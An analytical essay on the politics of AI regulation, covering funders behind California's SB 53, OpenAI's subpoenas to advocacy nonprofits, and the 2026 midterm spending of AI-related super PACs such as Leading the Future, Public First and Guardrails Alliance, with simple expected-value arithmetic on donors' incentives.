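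Beckstead is also a link to the donors. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and managed grants there, then ran the FTX Future Fund. A founder with that history can presumably get a meeting with most of the field's funders. But his career doesn't show who funds the Secure AI Project. Its endorsement of Steyer suggests that it is a 501(c)(4) rather than a charity, so it can probably keep its donors' names private.

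Wiener and the groups' leaders therefore probably assembled the coalition, while the donors had an earlier and less visible influence. Encode couldn't have sponsored two bills without money for its three employees. Donors chose which groups to fund, and that selection affected which ones had lawyers available when Wiener needed help. Evidence that a donor steered the coalition would be something like a grant proposal from before 2024 that offered money for a California bill, or a draft that changed after a donor objected.

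All the sponsors had reason to claim the victory, since a law is the best thing a lobbying group can show its funders. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credited Wiener and the three sponsors with leading the campaign, although it called the Secure AI Project the "Safe AI Project". Steyer's campaign described the Secure AI Project as the law's sponsor and didn't mention the other two. Each group can tell donors that it passed SB 53, and the donors will have trouble finding out which group did most of the work.

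### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Opponents of SB 1047 also said Hendrycks had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. They argued that a law requiring safety precautions could bring such companies more customers. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares.

Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity, then corrected this in a footnote. His stake in Gray Swan was worth far less. The $20 million was the value of xAI shares that Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said he had turned down.

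The accusation wasn't absurd. George Lemon, who made a fortune from the pension law he had lobbied for, shows that such an interest can drive a campaign. But the likely gain for Hendrycks was small. Suppose his shares were worth $1 million and the law would have raised their price by 30 per cent. If his lobbying increased its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, he could expect to make

$1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = $15,000

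Someone who mainly wanted money would have done much better to take the xAI shares. Giving up the Gray Swan stake removed even the small incentive it had given him, though it couldn't prove what his motives had been before.

Opponents had financial interests as well. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, published an influential article against SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten points out that neither the article nor the politicians who cited it mentioned her AI company. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in the company. Newsom then named Li first among his new advisers on AI, which gave an opponent of the bill a prominent place in the process that led to SB 53.

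### OpenAI's subpoenas

A year later, OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask who was funding its critics. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had supported his side on that issue. While the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, received a subpoena at home in Oklahoma, and his organisation got another.

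The subpoena to Encode asked about its funders and its dealings with Musk. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reports that it also sought documents on Musk's part in founding Encode and any messages between Encode and Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin said there were none. He told reporters that Musk didn't fund Encode and played no part in SB 53. Johnston joked that he wished Musk were paying him. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that his main complaint was that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner he had spoken to about its restructuring.

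Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had backed Musk in court without being fully open about who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Kwon also said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, had earlier accused the company's nonprofit critics of dodging questions about their money.

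OpenAI had some reason to ask. Musk founded a rival company, and a court might give less weight to a nonprofit's opinion if he were secretly paying for it. He also had an indirect connection to Encode as an early donor to FLI, which later supported Encode, though that support probably came from Buterin's gift. But this reason can't justify everything OpenAI requested. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that the subpoena asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI. Calvin wondered what OpenAI would gain from seeing how Encode had lobbied for a law that OpenAI had fought. He thought the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics.

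Newsom signed the bill despite the subpoenas. Calvin waited until then to give his full account, so as not to distract from the bill. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The blog Winsome Marketing wrote soon afterwards that Encode had formally told OpenAI it received no money from Musk, and that OpenAI had neither disputed this nor tried to enforce its demand. The post is weak evidence of how the dispute ended, because it dates from that week and OpenAI could have acted later.

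Subpoenas like these are more likely to deter a coalition's minor members than its leaders. Suppose a small charity values the goodwill it would gain by adding its name to a bill at $5,000, and sees a one-in-five chance of a subpoena that would cost $30,000 in legal fees. Its expected cost is $6,000, so it stays out. A core member that values the same bill at hundreds of thousands of dollars would carry on. All three sponsors of SB 53 stayed until the end, but they had more reason to stay than the coalition's other members.

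## Election groups of 2026: advocacy paid for by AI money

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, AI investors and an OpenAI executive began funding a new super PAC, Leading the Future, to help elect members of Congress who favoured light regulation. Two other groups, Public First and Guardrails Alliance, then formed to oppose it. All three spent on the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Even the smallest started with more than twice what the Center for AI Policy had spent in its two years in Washington.

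### Three groups and their founders

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, spending it against candidates who want regulation, and helping friendly candidates in both parties. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Leading the Future wants pre-emption, meaning one federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules.

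Public First opposes pre-emption and wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 with $5 million. Constantin (2026, *Guardrails Alliance*) describes it as a super PAC of tech workers and unions.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, political strategists | Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican), former members of Congress | Tech workers and unions |
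| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; AI researchers; unnamed donors | AI company employees; teachers' unions |
| Legal form | Super PAC, with a sister super PAC for each party and a linked 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(4) with three super PACs | Super PAC |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Binding safeguards, with states free to act | Strong rules, and making AI industry money a liability for candidates |
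| Candidates | Both parties, mostly likely winners | Both parties, including authors of state AI laws | Mainly opposes candidates whom Leading the Future supports |

Truman would have recognised this sequence, in which a new group disturbs other people and they organise in response. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to Public First's network, said that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him in particular. (The nickname a16z refers to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.)

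### A few large stakes

Olson expected small groups with large stakes to organise most easily, and Leading the Future fits this closely. Its main committee had received $75.98 million by October 14, 2026, according to federal records summarised in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm together gave $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Together, these donors supplied nearly 99 per cent of the money.

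For an investor, the gift can be a business decision. Suppose Andreessen Horowitz holds $10 billion of AI shares, and a light national law would make them worth 5 per cent more, or $500 million. Its $50 million pays off if it raises the law's chance of passing by more than

$50 million / $500 million = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. One group would struggle to achieve that much. If the law would raise the shares' value by 20 per cent, though, the gift needs to add only 2.5 points.

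The companies that didn't join fit Olson's theory less well. He expected the member with the most to gain to pay while smaller ones free-ride. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are investing enormous sums in AI, yet they kept to their ordinary corporate committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. The biggest companies may have been free-riding on a venture capital firm, or they may have thought an unpopular campaign would damage their consumer brands.

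Anthropic is also a single actor with a large stake. It gave Public First Action, Public First's 501(c)(4), $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, the gifts made up half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic said it gave because "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. David Sacks of the White House had earlier accused the company of using fear to get rules that suited it. Olson's arithmetic explains why one company might pay so much, but it doesn't show which motive was behind the gifts. A safety law would cost Anthropic money too, though less than it would cost a rival that had taken fewer precautions.

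Olson's theory has more trouble explaining gifts from worried employees. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of her company's shares, and a strict law would cut their price by 5 per cent. If her gift to Guardrails Alliance helps to pass the law, she loses $100,000. She would also be safer, but so would everyone else, and the earlier calculation for MIRI showed that fear for one's own life can't justify a gift like this. She is closer to what McCarthy and Zald call a conscience constituent, someone who gives without expecting a direct gain.

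Being few in number still helps the employees. Fifty people giving $100,000 each could have supplied the $5 million that Guardrails Alliance started with, and fifty colleagues can persuade one another in person. Guardrails Alliance also has money from two teachers' unions, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their donors. Teachers pay union dues largely for bargaining and legal help, so this money is close to Olson's by-product, even though AI safety is far from the unions' usual business.

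### Donors without names

Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. But Public First Action also funds three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, published before Anthropic's second gift, concluded that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money must have come from donors the public couldn't identify. Public First Action had sent them that much by then, and its only publicly known donor was Anthropic.

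This is legal because a super PAC only has to report the 501(c)(4) that gave it the money. Six people appear in the records because they gave to the super PACs directly, including Cohen and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Cohen said using a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

Anthropic's condition also restricted less than it seems to, because money Anthropic gives for other purposes can free other donors' money for elections. Suppose Public First Action has $10 million from unnamed donors and needs all of it for staff, polling and educational advertising. If Anthropic then covers those expenses, the group can send the whole $10 million to its super PACs.

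Public First asks AI companies to be open but keeps its own donors secret, which is more awkward because Leading the Future names its super PAC donors. *Transformer* made this criticism even though Public First is on the same side of the debate as Coefficient Giving, which provides most of *Transformer*'s money. Leading the Future isn't fully open either, since it funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has unnamed donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

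Secrecy makes donors' influence much harder to study. Researchers need to know who paid and when to tell whether donors funded a group that already agreed with them or changed what it did. If a donor had given Public First Action $2 million on condition that it back a particular candidate, the public records would look the same as they do now.

### One primary in New York

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat that the Democrats were certain to keep. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First's spending would have funded the Center for AI Policy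 for more than nine years.

Guardrails Alliance bought its first advertisements in this race. Just before the vote, Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that the group couldn't match the industry's spending, so it was trying to tell voters who was paying for the attacks.

Bores came second, although Public First spent nearly twice as much on him as his opponents spent. Nobody can say how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent of it.

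The defeat may have been more useful to Leading the Future as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the group had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether. If the intimidation worked, politicians in districts where the group spent nothing would have grown quieter about AI regulation after June, which might show in the bills they sponsored. Bores thought the spending had raised the issue's profile, and the spending did draw attention inside OpenAI.

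### The second $25 million

Early in 2026 the Brockmans had promised Leading the Future another $25 million. Greg Brockman described his political giving as part of OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies", in a WIRED interview that Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* relays. OpenAI said that the gifts were personal. (The couple had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in September 2025. Schouten (2026), in *Trump’s super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, describes that gift, which was separate.)

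Some OpenAI employees were already uncomfortable, and their protests grew after the Bores primary. In internal messages, they warned that Brockman's support for the group was hurting the company's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic. The news site Semafor published the leaked messages, which Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) summarises.

In late September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had dropped the second gift. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes Brockman's internal message to colleagues, in which he wrote that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that the couple had no plans to give more "at this time". He did not say he disagreed with the group.

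This was an indirect form of resource dependence. Leading the Future depended on Brockman, whose company depended on researchers who could easily find work at a rival. If the gift would have led ten of them to leave, and each would have cost $5 million to replace, OpenAI would have lost $50 million, twice what the super PAC would have gained. In Hirschman's terms, the employees used voice (they objected), and Brockman had reason to listen because they could also exit (leave the company).

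Protest also avoids most of the free-rider problem of donations, because a message to colleagues takes a few minutes and a company's leaders will notice a few dozen complaints from people they know. The employees who stopped $25 million from reaching Leading the Future may have achieved more than they could have by donating to Guardrails Alliance.

Other pressures pushed in the same direction. OpenAI was publicly asking for federal safety rules while Brockman, its president, funded a group that opposed restrictive ones, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman's message supports the employees' version because it mentioned the distraction inside the company, but he might have preferred to give that reason over others.

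### Advertisements about anything but AI

The donors cared about AI law, but most of the advertising they paid for didn't mention AI. According to the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, the advertisements were mostly about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's network told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and voters in Texas that a Republican was a "MAGA warrior".

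Public First, whose donors wanted the opposite policy to Leading the Future's, also ran separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. The similarity suggests that donors set the aims of both networks while consultants and voters' tastes decided the message, rather than that donors had something to hide. A Republican consultant in Texas told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was trying to be helpful to a campaign instead of talking about its own issue all the time. The advertisements were favours to candidates, part of a trade in Salisbury's sense, but with future members of Congress.

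Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, so the group had no earlier aims for the firm to change. The donors' politics didn't much limit which candidates it chose, though. Several of them supported Trump, and the White House was unhappy that the group also backed Democrats, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push*. The group kept backing both parties, presumably because a federal law would need votes from both.

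Selection is the better explanation for Anthropic and Public First, because Public First had announced its purpose and was already raising money before Anthropic's first gift. Anthropic's condition affected how the group could use that money, but there is no sign that it changed what the group asked for. Public First also wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause, and in July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). One reader of *Transformer* complained that the group was opposing more moderate Republicans by funding Trump supporters with no real commitment to safety.

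After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats, where one party is almost sure to win.

A shortage of money can't explain this retreat. The Brockmans' second gift would have added a third to Leading the Future's receipts, but the group's network still reported $34 million in cash without it. The retreat also began before their withdrawal. On September 16, two weeks before the withdrawal became public, the group announced $2 million for Republicans running for the Senate in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, all states that Republicans normally win.

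Critics think AI had become so unpopular that its money could hurt a candidate. Jeff Hauser, who runs a think tank opposed to corporate influence, told MarketWatch that candidates "don't want" the group's support; newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* carries his comments in Greek. That would explain why the group avoided races where a few thousand voters could matter. But a group that wanted access to the next Congress might back likely winners even if AI were popular, because a candidate who hardly needs the advertisements may still remember who paid for them. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

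Guardrails Alliance shifted towards the contested races that Leading the Future was moving away from. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the group announced $1.2 million in spending against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed. Its donors wanted to punish politicians for accepting the industry's help, so it had to target candidates who could lose.

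### What the wins are worth

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races still undecided. Public First had backed 17 candidates, 10 of whom won. Leading the Future's much higher win rate mostly reflects its choice of safe seats.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning, and 8 who each have a 30 per cent chance. If its money has no effect at all, it should expect

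(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.30) = 41.2

winners. Public First could have raised its success rate by adding twenty safe incumbents to its list, without changing who sat in Congress.

Five of Leading the Future's candidates had definitely lost. They seem to be Darline Graham (Senate, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), Jay Feely (Arizona) and Jimmy Gomez (California). All except Gomez were Republicans in a year when the country swung hard towards the Democrats. The Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

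The swing also explains much of Public First's record. Most of the Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, it backed a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, the industry's group. Leading the Future won there partly because it had backed the party the swing favoured.

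All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, four of them Republicans. If each Republican had a 75 per cent chance of losing that year whatever the group did, and the races were independent, the chance that all four would lose was about 32 per cent (0.75^4). It was higher if the races moved together, as they do in a national swing. Gage also warns against reading too much into the sweep.

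Gomez's defeat is the group's best evidence. He lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the swing between parties can't explain the result. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But Gonzales-Torres was a democratic socialist running to his left, and voters may have preferred her for reasons unrelated to AI.

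Voters also showed their dislike of AI where these groups weren't the main force. In an exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. Criticising AI companies might well have helped a candidate in 2026 even without support from a super PAC.

Helping a candidate win gives a group influence only if the winner then acts differently. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the advertisement about MAGA, wants federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of help, took a position closer to the group's, though he may have held it before the money arrived.

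### Why the totals disagree

News reports' totals for the groups' spending differed by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because the reports counted different things. In federal records, an "independent expenditure" is money a group spends, without coordinating with a campaign, on an advertisement or mailing that urges people to vote for or against a federal candidate.

| Amount | What it measures |
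|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said it had in commitments |
| $75.98 million | What its main committee had received by October 14 |
| $54 million or more | Its spending, as NDTV Profit reported after the vote |
| $47 million | What its main committee had passed to other committees by October 14 |
| $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by industry super PACs, to November 6 |
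| Over $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count |
| $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by all super PACs on the safety side, to November 6 |

Leading the Future's main committee reported no independent expenditures in the October summary. It transferred money to its sister committees, which bought the advertisements, so adding the transfers to the advertising would count the same dollars twice. The main committee had $23.8 million left and the whole network had about $34 million, so the sister committees held roughly $10 million. If they had received $47 million, they had spent about $37 million, which is close to the $34 million in spending that the Tech Oversight Project counted.

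The gap between that and $27.9 million is probably overheads, spending on state races such as Donalds's, and other costs that aren't independent expenditures in federal races. The figure of at least $54 million is harder to match. It is close to the $52.2 million that had left the main committee by mid-October, so it may include transfers that the sister committees hadn't yet spent.

Public First's $63 million can't all have been independent spending on federal candidates, because its super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and several other groups together spent only $44.4 million that way. Anthropic's condition may explain the difference. If it applied to both gifts, about $40 million of the $80 million that Public First Action raised couldn't be used for federal elections. The $63 million probably includes spending on state races and on advertising about AI policy that didn't ask for votes.

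Reported totals can differ even for a single race. Reported support for Graham in South Carolina ranges from just over $2 million, which counts only one of the network's committees, to $4.8 million, which counts two. Federal records showed $3.2 million on November 6.

Committees had to file their post-election reports by December 3. Those reports cover October 15 to November 23, according to UA.News' *Super PAC Trumpa wydał 471 mln dolarów na wybory w USA*, so they include the last weeks of advertising and any late gifts. They are the right place to check the final balances, but they won't list the donors to Public First Action.

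### Waiting for 2028

Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 senators can block a bill, and the Republicans have 44. But Leading the Future also needs 60 votes for the federal law it wants, which would pre-empt state AI laws. If Congress passes nothing, states remain free to regulate AI, which suits Public First better than Leading the Future.

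Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and says it is planning for 2028. A super PAC can survive for years on that, because it spends nearly all its money on advertising, which it can stop buying between elections. It has no members to keep happy and only a few staff to pay. Its weakness is that it relies on few donors. It has lost Brockman and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder in its network, who said in October that he wouldn't give again. That leaves Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's investments still give it a reason to donate, unless it decides that the group's reputation now harms the firm's own cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

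Public First is also likely to last. Anthropic's condition may help it survive between elections, because money it can't spend on elections is still useful when Congress is writing laws. Employees who can sell AI company shares could also give it more before 2028. But if Anthropic stopped giving, Public First would have to replace half its income.

Guardrails Alliance has the least money and the least certain future. It formed to fight Leading the Future, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds and the industry's super PACs close, its donors will have less reason to give, and so will people like Cohen who support Public First mainly to counter the other side. Guardrails Alliance may find a more lasting purpose in pressuring politicians directly. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Action, apparently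 a sister organisation, had threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they refused to commit to safety rules.

In November the Democratic National Committee announced that presidential candidates must denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4)s if they want to take part in the party's 2028 primary debates. The rule makes those advertisements less attractive to buy, but it can't stop the groups from buying them. It doesn't cover advertisements that discuss only policy, so Public First could still spend Anthropic's money on those.
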